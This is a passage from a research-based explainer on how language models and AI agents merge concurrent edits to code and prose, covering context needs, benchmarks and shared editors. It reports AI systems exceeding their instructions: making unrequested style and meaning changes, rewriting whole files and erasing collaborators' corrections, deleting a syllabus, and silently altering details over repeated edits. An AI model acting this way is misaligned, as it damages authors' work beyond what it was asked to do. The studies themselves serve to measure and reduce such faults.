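Shen disagrees with the emphasis on abstention and argues that developers gain more from a proposal they can check for every conflict than from slightly better proposals for only some.

The threshold at the start of this section applies when a wrong merge goes into the text unchecked. If an author reads it first, the average loss depends on how often they catch the mistake. Suppose the loss from a wrong proposal is 0.2 when the author catches it and 2 when they don't. If they catch nine out of ten, the average loss is 0.38, and a proposal is worth making when its chance of being right is above 28%. If they catch only half, the average loss is 1.1 and the threshold rises to 52%.

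Shen's argument is therefore strong for mistakes that are easy to see, such as a missing line. It is weaker for the merge that charges 58.50, which looks as reasonable as the one that charges 59. Kaddour and colleagues studied only models, but a finished merge may reassure a human reader in the same way. An editor that stores conflicts could reduce this risk by showing the author the left and right versions before the model's proposal.

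## What must a merger know about the authors' aims?

Nothing in the shop's `Order` class shows whether the 10% discount should cover shipping. Anyone who merges the two edits, human or machine, has to learn this from somewhere else or guess. In the December 2024 discussion of language models and collaborative editing, one participant argued that a machine can only guess, because merging people's texts is partly politics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

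1. To agree on a combined text, its authors need a shared context, a shared understanding of what the text is for, and a shared view of how readers will take it.
2. What that context includes depends on the professional, personal and cultural situation of all the authors together.
3. Nobody can give a machine this context in a systematic form.
4. The machine's choice therefore need not match what the authors intended or expected.
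5. So the machine does not settle the matter between the writers. It joins them as one more writer.

### Testing the steps

The first step describes what authors need to agree, but a merge often needs less. If Alice and Bob correct typos in different sentences, one merge suits them both whatever they think the document is for. To find out what the merger needs to know, one could list the aims each author might plausibly have had and work out the best merge for every combination. If the best merge is always the same, the merger doesn't need to know the aims. Otherwise, it needs only enough facts to tell apart the combinations that call for different merges, and for `Order` one fact is enough.

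Suppose a leaflet says "Take two tablets daily." One doctor changes this to "Take one tablet twice a day" and another to "Take one tablet every 12 hours." Both want the same doses, but the first thinks exact hours will put patients off, and the second thinks patients will otherwise take both tablets before lunch. A merger that knew everything about the two doctors would still need to know something about the patients who read the leaflet.

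The second step was a reply to a proposal that authors attach conditions to their edits, for example that a changed word matters only if the rest of the sentence stays. Another participant objected that any such note would miss some case. Suppose a notice says "The lift is slow." Alice changes "slow" to "out of order" and notes that her edit applies as long as the sentence stays. Bob changes "lift" to "staircase". The sentence is still there, so her condition is met, and the merged notice says "The staircase is out of order." No fixed form of note covers every conflict, but a language model can read notes in any form and might detect that this result is implausible.

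The participant assumed the third step without arguing for it, and it is the one experiments can test. Authors leave a good deal of context in commit messages, comments and the rest of their edits.

The fourth step rules out a guarantee, but not frequent success. On Merge-Bench, the best model matched the developers in most of the Java conflicts, although it saw little more than the three versions. But in the discussion that czx111331 started in June 2026, a commenter wrote that working out the combined intent of two people who can't see each other's changes would require mind-reading. Even mind-reading might not be enough. Alice and Bob each had an aim for their own edit, but neither had any view of the combination, because neither knew about the other's edit. The merger has to predict what they would accept once they knew.

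The fifth step applies to whatever the authors left open. In `return price * count * 0.9 + shipping;`, the authors supplied the discount and the shipping cost, and the model decided only that the discount wouldn't apply to shipping. Ordinary algorithms also make choices that nobody intended, as when Peritext picks one of two highlight colours. But Peritext follows a rule that its designers published, and it never adds words. A model's choice depends on how it interprets the text, as a human editor's would, so "one more writer" is a fair description. Whether anyone is accountable for the model's choices is a separate question.

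### A renamed to-do item

Another participant proposed a simple test for merging systems. One person renames a to-do item in a way that changes its meaning, while another marks it as done. Suppose the item is "Call the plumber". Alice changes it to "Call the electrician", and Bob ticks it off. The same two edits fit at least three stories:

| Why Alice renamed the item | Whom Bob called | What the list should show |
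|---|---|---|
| "Plumber" was a slip, and both had always meant the electrician | The electrician | Electrician, done |
| The fault turned out to be electrical | The plumber | Electrician, not done |
| She thought the plumber was dealt with and reused the line for the next job | The plumber | Plumber, done; electrician, not done |

A system that merges the name and the tick separately shows "Call the electrician" as done, which is right only in the first story. The participant wanted developers to be able to set a rule that changing the text cancels the tick. That rule is right in the second story, loses the record of the plumber in the third, and wrongly reopens the item in the first. It may still be a sensible default, because a wrongly reopened item leads to an unnecessary phone call, while a wrongly ticked one may leave the house without power.

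A language model can also use the words. If Alice had only changed "Call teh plumber" to "Call the plumber", the edit would show that the tick should stay. In the table's three stories, the model would need to know whom Bob called, and his messages to Alice might reveal that. But if Alice and Bob disagree about whom to hire, what the list should say can't be determined from any record. The intent behind an edit can therefore be clear from the edits, recorded somewhere the model was not shown, or incompatible with the other author's intent. In the last case, the conflict can be resolved only by negotiation or by someone with the authority to decide.

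### Reading the aim from the edits

Most merges only reuse existing lines, so the edits usually contain the text of the answer. But a developer still has to choose which lines to keep. One who keeps the whole left version has decided that the right version's change can be dropped, possibly for reasons that appear in neither version.

Sometimes the aim appears in the edits, but away from the lines that clash. In the Java project fastjson, left's author removed the import of the class `Introspector`, while right's author added a call to its method `Introspector.decapitalize`. Git merged the edits without a textual conflict, but the result did not compile. This is a build conflict, a semantic conflict that appears when someone tries to build the program.

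Left's author had also replaced the existing calls to `Introspector.decapitalize` with calls to the project's own `decapitalize`, so that the code no longer depended on `Introspector`. Restoring the import, the obvious repair, would make the program compile but undo that work. The developers instead changed right's new call to match the others.

Towqir, Zang and colleagues, in *How Effectively Do Large Language Models Help with Build Conflict Resolution?*, tested how much of the surrounding edits a model needs. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini 83 build conflicts from 55 real merges, using six prompt designs. A minimal diff contained only the edits that caused the conflict, and a full diff contained every change on that side of the merge. Three of the researchers compared each answer by hand with the developers' repair and accepted it if it had the same effect.

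| What the prompt contained | Conflicts resolved, out of 83 |
|---|---|
| Minimal diffs | 40 |
| Full diffs | 24 |
| Minimal and full diffs | 51 |
| Minimal diffs and 16 general rules | 39 |
| Minimal diffs and example edits from the same merge | 46 |
| Minimal diffs, rules and examples | 46 |

Full diffs were the least useful on their own but the most useful when combined with minimal diffs. Given only full diffs, o4-mini had to find the conflict first, and about half of the 123 conflicts it reported did not exist. In seven cases the full diffs were also too long for the model. When the minimal diffs showed where the conflict was, the model could use the full diffs to infer what each author had been doing.

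The rules described what developers usually do, such as restoring a removed import if the other side needs it. That rule gives the wrong answer in fastjson. It also misled the model in Jedis, where left's author had removed the field `timeout` and right's author had added a method that used it. The model applied the import rule to the field and restored `timeout`, whereas the developers had removed it from the new method. Such rules are evidence about programmers in general, and o4-mini had probably already learned most of them in training.

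The example edits showed how one of the authors had already adapted other code to the same change. They helped, but they could also mislead. In Redisson, right's author added a parameter to a constructor, the code that sets up a new object, and supplied it in existing calls. Left's author meanwhile added a second constructor that called the first without the new parameter. Following the example would have meant supplying the parameter there too, but the developers deleted left's constructor, for reasons the edits do not show.

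When the prompt included both minimal and full diffs, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 59 conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 54 and Llama 4 Maverick resolved 21. These three models received only that prompt, so the ranking of the prompts is based only on o4-mini's results. The researchers ran the tests between August and December 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model to solve a conflict from Hazelcast. Left's author had renamed the class `TypeSerializerConfig` to `SerializerConfig` and the matching setting from "type-serializer" to "serializer". Right's author had added code that used both old names. O4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 updated the class name but not the setting name. Their merges would have looked up the setting under its old name, which would not have caused a compiler error.

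O4-mini resolved 15 of the 83 conflicts with every prompt and failed to resolve 17 with any prompt. In 12 of those 17, the developers' repair departed from usual practice and the program's context gave little or no hint of it. In one kind of case, one side renamed something, the other side added a use of it, and the developers deleted the new use instead of updating the name. So for about one conflict in seven, even the full diffs probably did not contain the authors' aim. Nobody asked the developers, so it isn't clear whether the reason was in a message somewhere or one side overruled the other.

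### Context from elsewhere in the code

Zhang and colleagues tested how context affected a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's handling of 8,284 merges. They compared giving the model neighbouring lines with giving it context selected by Rover, which follows dependencies between pieces of code.

| Context | Similarity to the developers' merge |
|---|---|
| 5 neighbouring lines | 59.6% |
| 20 neighbouring lines | 60.1% |
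| 50 neighbouring lines | 60.0% |
| Dependencies up to 4 steps away | 68.1% |
| Dependencies up to 10 steps away | 65.8% |

In one conflict from the Python interpreter, going from four steps to ten added 64 pieces of code. Most of them called the conflicting function without passing it any data, and similarity fell from 66% to 57%.

Code far from a conflict can reveal what each author was trying to do. In a conflict over a function called `netdev_init`, one author had improved the function's error handling and the other had added a configuration step. Given only the neighbouring lines, models often kept one change and dropped the other. In another file, both authors had added a field to the same data structure, one to track errors and the other to monitor performance. These fields showed that the changes served separate purposes, and when the prompt included them, the model kept both changes.

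Rover's context also did better when the researchers checked by hand a sample with equal numbers of Rover's good, middling and poor results. They accepted 139 of 300 merges made with Rover's context and 111 of 285 made with 20 neighbouring lines. But the benefit depended on the model. Rover's context raised the similarity from 82.2% to 86.1% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but lowered it from 73.8% to 65.3% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

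### Reasons that people wrote down

Code shows what a change does, while a commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a change, may give its purpose. *PATCH* (2025) compared the two as context for repairing bugs. Adding the commit message improved the share of bugs fixed on the first answer by 4.24% for ChatGPT and 6.00% for GPT-4. Adding code that the faulty part depended on improved it by 2.25% and 2.89%.

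The comparison probably overstates how useful commit messages are. A programmer normally writes the message after finishing a repair, so it can reveal part of the answer. In a merge, both sides' messages already exist, and a model can fairly use them. But each message describes only one edit, and its author wrote it without knowing about the other. For example, a model can't tell from "Add 10% discount" whether the discount covers shipping.

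A description of the other author's change helped a great deal in Xia and colleagues' test, but Mediratta and colleagues' agents overwrote more of the earlier work when they were given the history of edits.

*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes collecting aims before anyone writes code. Each worker, human or AI agent, declares its task, the version it starts from, the operations it plans, what it must preserve and how to check the result. A program then compares the declarations and can stop two workers from claiming incompatible rights over the same code. These declarations would give a merger much of the information that commit messages leave out. Few people would write one before correcting a paragraph, though an AI agent can do so for every task.

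For prose, the closest equivalent to a commit message is a margin comment or a reply to a reviewer. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys research on edit intentions, which it defines as the goals behind specific edits. Researchers sort these into categories such as fluency, elaboration (adding information), verification (correcting facts or adding sources) and simplification. In most datasets, people assign the labels by hand, usually from the text before and after the edit.

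Such labels are often too coarse for merging. "Simplification" might explain why Alice deleted the sentence about the dull walls, but not whether she would want it back after Carol's correction. Lan and colleagues also assume that each edit action has a single intention. But Alice may have cut the sentence because it was both out of date and badly placed, and Carol's rewrite fixes only the first fault.

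### Guessing and asking

People who merge edits also guess at the authors' aims. A programmer who resolves a conflict in a colleague's code may have only the three versions and a one-line commit message, so the December 2024 argument applies to that programmer too. The usual answer is that people can ask. One participant in that discussion noted that someone who corrects a word in Google Docs and sees a colleague delete the sentence can ask what is going on.

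The scoring used earlier for abstention, with 1 for a right merge and −2 for a wrong one, can also show when a model should ask the author a question. If asking carries a penalty of q and the reply makes the right merge certain, asking scores 1 − q. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores −0.2 on average if it merges without asking and 0 if it abstains, so it should ask whenever q is below 1. A model with a 95% chance averages 0.85 by merging at once, so it should ask only if q is below 0.15. In practice, the author may be unavailable or may have forgotten the reason for the edit, so asking may not settle the merge.

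The best question for the model to ask is one whose answer helps it choose between the possible merges. "Does the discount cover shipping?" is more useful than "How should I resolve this conflict?", which leaves the user to do the whole merge. For the to-do item, the model could first ask Bob whom he had called. If he had called the electrician, the model would not need to ask Alice anything.

Merge-Bench and ConflictAgent gave models no way to question an author, so the evidence on asking questions comes from other programming tasks. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear tasks vague and tests whether the model asks for the missing details. For example, it changes "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" to "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'."

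In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an AI agent has to build a program from incomplete requirements. It can question a simulated client that has the complete requirements. Another model checks that each reply is accurate and reveals no more than the agent asked for. *SWE-Clar* scores the agent's grasp of the requirements separately from its finished program, so a failure to ask can be told apart from a failure to build.

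The agent is instructed to ask in both tests, so they can't show whether it would realise by itself that it needed to. Asking is also easier in the tests than in a merge, because the simulated client already has the full answer. In a merge, each of the two authors knows only part of it, and some of the answer may not exist until they have talked to each other.

*CooperBench* comes closer, because it gives two AI agents different requests for the same code and lets them exchange messages. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied both requests in about 25% of cases, roughly half as often as a single agent that received both. Messages reduced textual conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines but still failed, because they never discussed the values their code should use.

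The agents' questions did not seem to help much. Runs without a textual conflict had about two planning messages per question, while runs with a conflict had 1.3. The researchers regard questions as a symptom of trouble, since agents that are already struggling ask more. Many questions also went unanswered. In one run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply, and both agents continued on assumptions that might be incompatible.

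Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent stated its plan in the first message and in 51.5% of the others. Sharing aims before editing may therefore be better than asking about them afterwards, although agents that plan early may simply do better in general.

Agents also failed after receiving their partner's plan. The researchers examined 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% of the failures to agents that did not take this plan into account. A merging model could likewise receive a clear statement of intent and fail to act on it.

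### When the authors want incompatible things

Suppose Alice wants to remove the sentence about the dull walls because it puts visitors off, and Bob wants to keep it because visitors have complained that the photographs misled them. Both have explained their aims fully, so more information about those aims would not settle the conflict. Shen similarly says that true conflicts have no correct answer independent of context.

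Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the problem of serving several people as maximising a weighted sum. For two authors and a possible merge a, it is

```
value(a) = w_Alice × U_Alice(a) + w_Bob × U_Bob(a)
```

where U is how well the merge serves each author and w is how much that author's wishes count. Suppose removing the sentence is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, and keeping it is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The better choice then depends entirely on the weights.

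A model may find a third wording, such as "The walls still have their plain original colour", which is worth 0.7 to each of them. If their weights are equal, at 0.5 each, this compromise scores 0.7 and the two alternatives score 0.5. But if Alice is in charge of the guide and has a weight of 0.8, removing the sentence scores highest, at 0.8. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, the weights come from outside the model. For a shared text, they might come from a rule that gives each section an owner, or from negotiation between the authors. A commenter in the June 2026 discussion said that conflicts often have social or political causes, or come from a misunderstanding, and concluded that merge tools should help the people involved to communicate.

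Yang and colleagues tested whether models can at least apply a rule about authority. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models and asks for a company-wide announcement. An engineer asks to continue development and to post updates on a personal blog. The model must decide which instructions to follow, under the rule that the more senior person prevails when instructions conflict. Across 26 models and several kinds of task, the researchers found that even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed.

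They suggest that training is partly to blame, because it usually presents all instructions as coming from a single user. They warn that without an explicit rule for settling disagreements, a model may favour whoever writes more assertively. In a merge, the comment "This must stay" could then prevail over a polite comment that gives a better reason for cutting the sentence.

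## How well do models handle prose, and what else do they change?

Researchers can run a merged program's tests or compare it with the merge that developers committed. Prose has no tests, and it often has no single right merge either. Suppose the guide to the old house contains the sentence "The house dates from 1840." Left's author adds "and belonged to a wool merchant", while right's author adds "and has twelve rooms". Either of these merges would probably satisfy both authors:

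- The house dates from 1840, has twelve rooms and belonged to a wool merchant.
- This twelve-room house dates from 1840 and belonged to a wool merchant.

If the authors had settled on one of them, a comparison of the text would count the other as a failure.

Schesch and Ernst's Merge-Bench collection covers only code, and as of December 2026 no comparable collection of prose merges seems to exist. Material for one is also harder to find. Git keeps both versions and the merge someone made from them, but an editor like Google Docs usually doesn't have two finished versions to store. The evidence on prose comes from developers' own trials and from experiments on related tasks.

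The models that antics tried often kept only one of two similar sentences that different authors had added, though antics called the results imperfect and gave no figures. Keeping only one sentence isn't always right. If Alice adds "Please book in advance" under the opening hours and Bob adds "Book ahead, because weekend tours fill up" under the directions, a merge that keeps only Alice's sentence removes the repetition but also the reason for booking ahead. Authors might also want some sentences, such as a fire warning, to appear in both places.

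### Combining people's opinions

The nearest controlled evidence on turning several people's views into one text comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), which tested Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" with 5,734 participants. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political or social question, and the machine drafts a statement that the whole group might accept. The members criticise the draft, and the machine revises it.

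*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that the machine consists of two language models, one that writes candidate statements and one that predicts how much people will endorse them. More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators (50% would have meant no difference). Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues found that groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people merely shared their opinions. The experiments used a version of Chinchilla in 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), so a current model might do better.

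*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the model's first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers. After participants criticised these, the revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional share, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to write about it. In this experiment, the model therefore did not write down only what the majority thought, but the minority had a chance to object before the text was final.

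Critics doubt that approval of a statement shows agreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiment cannot show whether the participants reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found a framing that nobody minded. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

Other systems present a range of opinions instead of a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, where participants vote on each other's statements and see how their opinions cluster. It also cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally. A committee's report could use this method to print a minority view beside the majority's, but a visitor guide has to give one opening time.

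Merging edits differs from this task. The participants supplied opinions rather than versions of a text, so the machine had no base version or wording to preserve and could write everything from scratch. A merge should leave alone whatever neither author changed. The participants also rated and criticised each statement, whereas a merge tool normally produces its text without consulting the authors.

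A group statement can also win approval by being vague. Suppose the guide gives no opening time, and Alice adds that the house opens at 9 while Bob adds that it opens at 10. Both might rate "The house opens in the morning" highly, since neither can call it false, but it doesn't tell a visitor whether the house is open at 9:15. For a real disagreement about content, though, a merge tool could copy the procedure by drafting several versions, showing the authors the most promising one, and revising it after they object.

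### Changes nobody asked for

In the December 2024 discussion of collaborative editing, Gentle warned that models tend to make other small changes when they merge text, such as adding or removing commas in prose or changing the formatting of code. Gentle would not let a model edit prose or code without reviewing the result. Several experiments have since measured such changes, but in text that models were revising rather than merging.

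*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

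When told to make minimal edits, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the drafts and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. Some of the models' edits also changed the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the student's conclusion but dropped "perhaps". The reversed comparison now contradicts that conclusion.

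The expert's comments may explain part of this, because many asked for changes to the content, which conflicted with an instruction to leave it alone. But the shift towards emotional language was larger when the researchers withheld the comments. The choice of small models matters more, because larger ones might follow a narrow instruction better.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They revised 300 personal stories under three different instructions, and van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. All three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. They used longer words, more varied vocabulary and more elaborate punctuation, with fewer contractions and less use of "I". Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller without altering their direction. That instruction worked well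 against additions, such as literary flourishes, but less well at protecting the contractions and first-person phrases that the models tend to remove.

The pattern of changes was almost the same at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures, so random sampling is unlikely to explain Gentle's commas. A program that tried to match each rewritten story to its original by style succeeded for only 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, and did barely better than chance on the other two models' versions. If Alice writes chattily and Bob writes formally, a passage merged by a model may not sound like either of them.

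The models also used more abstract language and fewer causal connectives such as "because". This could make later merges harder, since a "because" clause is sometimes the only record of an author's aim.

All this overstates how much a merge would change, because "Please rewrite the following story" invites a model to change the style and a merge prompt does not. Grammar correction is closer to merging, and *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models correcting grammar routinely mix necessary corrections with changes that only make the text more fluent.

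A model can also change how firmly a text supports one side. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who let a model write much of the text were neutral 69% more often than essays by people who had no model. Participants chose how much to rely on the model, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. If the model did cause the difference, this is a risk when merging two opposing claims, because a neutral sentence is the easiest way to combine them and may be something neither author wanted.

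Models also make unnecessary changes to code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs, made by five frontier models, that passed the tests but changed far more than the fault required. The extra changes often went beyond style. For example, models wrapped a function in defensive checks or changed the form of its output. Telling the models to preserve the original code helped. The tests did not reveal the extra changes, so a reviewer would have had to read every repair to find them.

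### Damage over many edits

A shared document may go through dozens of merges, so a fault that is rare in one merge can still matter. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how intact documents remain when a model edits them repeatedly. Its test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction.

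Each editing task comes with its inverse. In one example, the model receives a non-profit organisation's accounts and splits them into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one list ordered by date. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so the researchers can measure damage without having people write reference answers. They chain ten round trips together, for a total of 20 edits. The models also receive some related documents they don't need, as they would in a real workplace.

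A separate program for each field scores the result by its content. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it considerably.

The table gives the average scores, out of 100, of six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
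|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the top three models lost about 25%, and all 19 lost about 50%. A short test can miss differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but almost 16 points apart after 20.

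Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models met that standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, met it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did worse on documents that read like ordinary prose than on repetitive or highly structured ones, so success at merging code may not carry over to reports and articles.

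A typical document came through most round trips nearly intact and lost a large part of its content in one or two, although the averages suggest a slow decay. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, and 55% of its runs included at least one. An author who checks the first few merges and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned little about the next one.

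The weakest models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly altered it. Deletion accounted for only 22% to 27% of the damage done by the two Claude models. People tend to notice when text disappears. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported a loss that also included a year of lecture notes. An altered detail, such as a wrong quantity in a recipe, is much harder to spot when the text is still the right length.

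A second model may not spot the damage either. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well documents had survived. When a document's length gave no clue, the model's ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from their programs. Models used as judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

Four OpenAI models scored 6 points lower on average when they had simple tools for reading files, writing them and running code. The models often wrote out whole files, even though a tool that replaces only the relevant words should protect the rest of a document. They also had to read two to five times as much text as they did without tools. Better models ran code more often, and GPT-5.4 scored only 3 points lower with the tools.

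Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits in a separate test, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8, though the difference was less than half a point after only two edits.

Tasks that involved splitting and merging documents were among the hardest for GPT-5.2, the only model the researchers analysed in this way. The effect was statistically clear over 14,973 round trips but small. The correlation between such tasks and the score was −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation. These merges were also easier than merges of concurrent edits in one respect, because the expense files came from a single list and the model had no conflicts to resolve.

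### What the test leaves out

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper had attracted attention, explains the paper's limits. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in which nobody checks the document between edits. Many real systems include people or programs that do. The tools were simpler than those in commercial products, and the scores don't measure whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. The notes put the loss for strong models in this test at 19% to 34% over 20 edits, and at under 1% for Python.

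The DELEGATE-52 paper also points out that its scoring ignores formatting and style, so a model could add a comma to every sentence and still score 100. The benchmark therefore doesn't detect the changes that Gentle complained about. Van Nuenen's test mostly misses the damage that DELEGATE-52 measures.

Other limits make the results look better than they should. In about a sixth of the steps the researchers checked, the model had carried out only part of the instruction. A half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so it scores better. Every edit also had to have an inverse, which rules out instructions like "make this paragraph friendlier".

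There seem to be no public DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since the paper. In the paper's test, GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 and a version of GPT-4o released 16 months earlier scored 14.7, so current models may well do less damage. But precise editing was still a problem in November 2026, when *WordEval* (2026) tested eight AI agent systems on documents in Microsoft Word. It checked whether each system had made the requested change and left the rest of the document alone. Many of the systems struggled even with single operations, and the strongest one did worse when a task combined several. The test documents were artificial, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary office work.

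### How small losses add up

If every edit preserves the same share r of a document's content, the share left after n edits is

```
share left = r^n
```

| Loss per edit | Left after 20 edits |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.0% |
| 0.5% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 81.8% |
| 1.4% | 75.4% |
| 3% | 54.4% |
| 5% | 35.8% |

The three best models lose about 25% over 20 edits, or only 1.4% per edit. To count as ready, a model must lose no more than about 0.1% per edit, or one word in a thousand.

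The formula is too pessimistic when applied to the first results. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% over its first two edits, or about 2.9% per edit. At that rate it would have scored about 56 after 20 edits, but it scored 71.5. One likely reason is that some documents are much more fragile than others. Suppose half of them lose nothing and the other half lose 6% per edit. The average loss on the first edit is 3%, but after 20 edits the average document retains 64.5%, well above the 54.4% in the table, because half the documents are still intact.

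Another reason is that most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so some tasks were repeated, and repeating a task does less harm than starting a new one. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored about 87 after ten round trips with the same task and about 67 after ten with a mixture of tasks. Merging a shared document is probably closer to the mixed case, since each conflict is new.

*NetlistBench* (2026) shows similar compounding inside a single request. It tests models on requests for several interdependent edits to netlists, text files that list the parts of an electronic circuit and how they connect. Claude got 80% of the three-edit requests right. If each edit had the same independent chance of success, Claude would get 33% of the 15-edit requests right, but it got 26%. GPT-4.1 went from 71% to 34%, where the same calculation gives 18%. The calculation gives a rough idea of the decline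 but is a poor forecast for any one model.

Checking each merge limits how errors accumulate, because an error that an author corrects does not carry over into the next edit. If each edit lost 1.4% of the content and authors caught nine tenths of that loss, the document would retain about 97% after 20 edits instead of 75%. They would probably catch less of the altered content, because it looks like ordinary text.

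A merge tool can also reduce the damage by restricting how much the model writes. In DELEGATE-52's main test, models wrote out whole files, so each edit could damage any sentence. ConflictAgent inserts the model's answer only where the conflict was. Suppose a document has 5,000 tokens, each conflict covers 100, and the model damages 3% of whatever it writes. Twenty merges in different places would damage 60 tokens, or 1.2% of the document. If the model rewrote the whole document each time, it would damage about 46%.

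A program can highlight every word and comma in the conflicting passage that occurs in neither author's version, and list any word that both versions contain but the merge lacks. In the essay about self-driving cars, this would have caught "drawbacks", "benefits" and the missing "perhaps", but not "the cons do not outweigh the perks", which reverses the student's argument using the student's own words.

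Restricting the model to the marked passage also prevents it from repairing semantic conflicts elsewhere in the document, such as an old term in a co-author's new section.

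## What happens when an AI agent edits a document alongside people?

An AI agent that edits a shared document works from a copy. People keep typing while it reads the text, spends seconds or minutes producing new text, and writes the result back. Suppose Alice asks an agent to make the two sentences in the guide to the old house friendlier.

| Time | What happens | Shared document afterwards |
|---|---|---|
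| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the document | The house dates from 1840. It opens daily at 9. |
| 10:00:20 | Bob corrects the year | The house dates from 1842. It opens daily at 9. |
| 10:00:40 | Bob adds the closing day | The house dates from 1842. It opens daily except Monday at 9. |
| 10:01:00 | The agent writes back the whole file | The house dates from 1840. It opens daily at 9, so come any day you like. |

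Both of Bob's corrections are gone, although nobody asked the agent to change the year or the opening days. Programmers call this a lost update. Two people saving the same file can also cause one, but an agent makes it more likely because it often writes out the whole text to change a few words, and a minute may pass after it reads the document before it writes.

### Small edits from a private copy

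The first version of Sim, a product in which several people and an AI agent can write in the same file, erased what people had just typed. The model's text arrived in chunks, and the program replaced the whole document with the new text each time a chunk arrived.

Their solution has three steps:

1. When the agent starts, the program makes a private copy of the document that nobody else can change.
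2. For each chunk, the program updates the private copy to match the agent's text and records the insertions and deletions this took.
3. It sends only those insertions and deletions to the shared document, a CRDT, which merges them as it would a person's keystrokes.

In the timeline, the agent's only change is to insert ", so come any day you like" after "9", so both of Bob's corrections survive. The program finds this change by comparing the agent's text with the private copy, which serves as the base, as in a three-way merge. If it compared the agent's text with the live document instead, the year and the closing day would also differ, and it would change both back.

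The shared document now reads: "The house dates from 1842. It opens daily except Monday at 9, so come any day you like." Nobody's work is lost, but the second sentence contradicts itself, because the agent wrote "so come any day you like" for a version that said the house opened every day.

Sim's developers also tested what happens when the agent rewrites a document and deletes a paragraph that someone is editing. They expected the person's new text to vanish, but the CRDT kept it and attached it to whatever survived nearby. They were pleased that nothing was lost, but the text ended up somewhere its author did not put it, which is the same problem as the stray "u" on a larger scale.

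In Sim, a person's undo command reverses only that person's own edits. Bob therefore doesn't have to step back through the agent's edits to undo his own, but Alice can't use undo to remove text she asked the agent to write.

### Checking before writing

The contradiction about Mondays is an example of working from old text, which Mani calls stale context in *CRDTs Are Not Enough When Your Coworker Is an AI Agent*. Mani works at ProductNow on an editor in which several people can each run an agent. When the editor treated the agents as ordinary participants in the CRDT, they overwrote sections that people were editing. Agents also rewrite whole paragraphs, whereas people change individual words, and they lack people's habit of working elsewhere when they see a colleague's cursor in a section.

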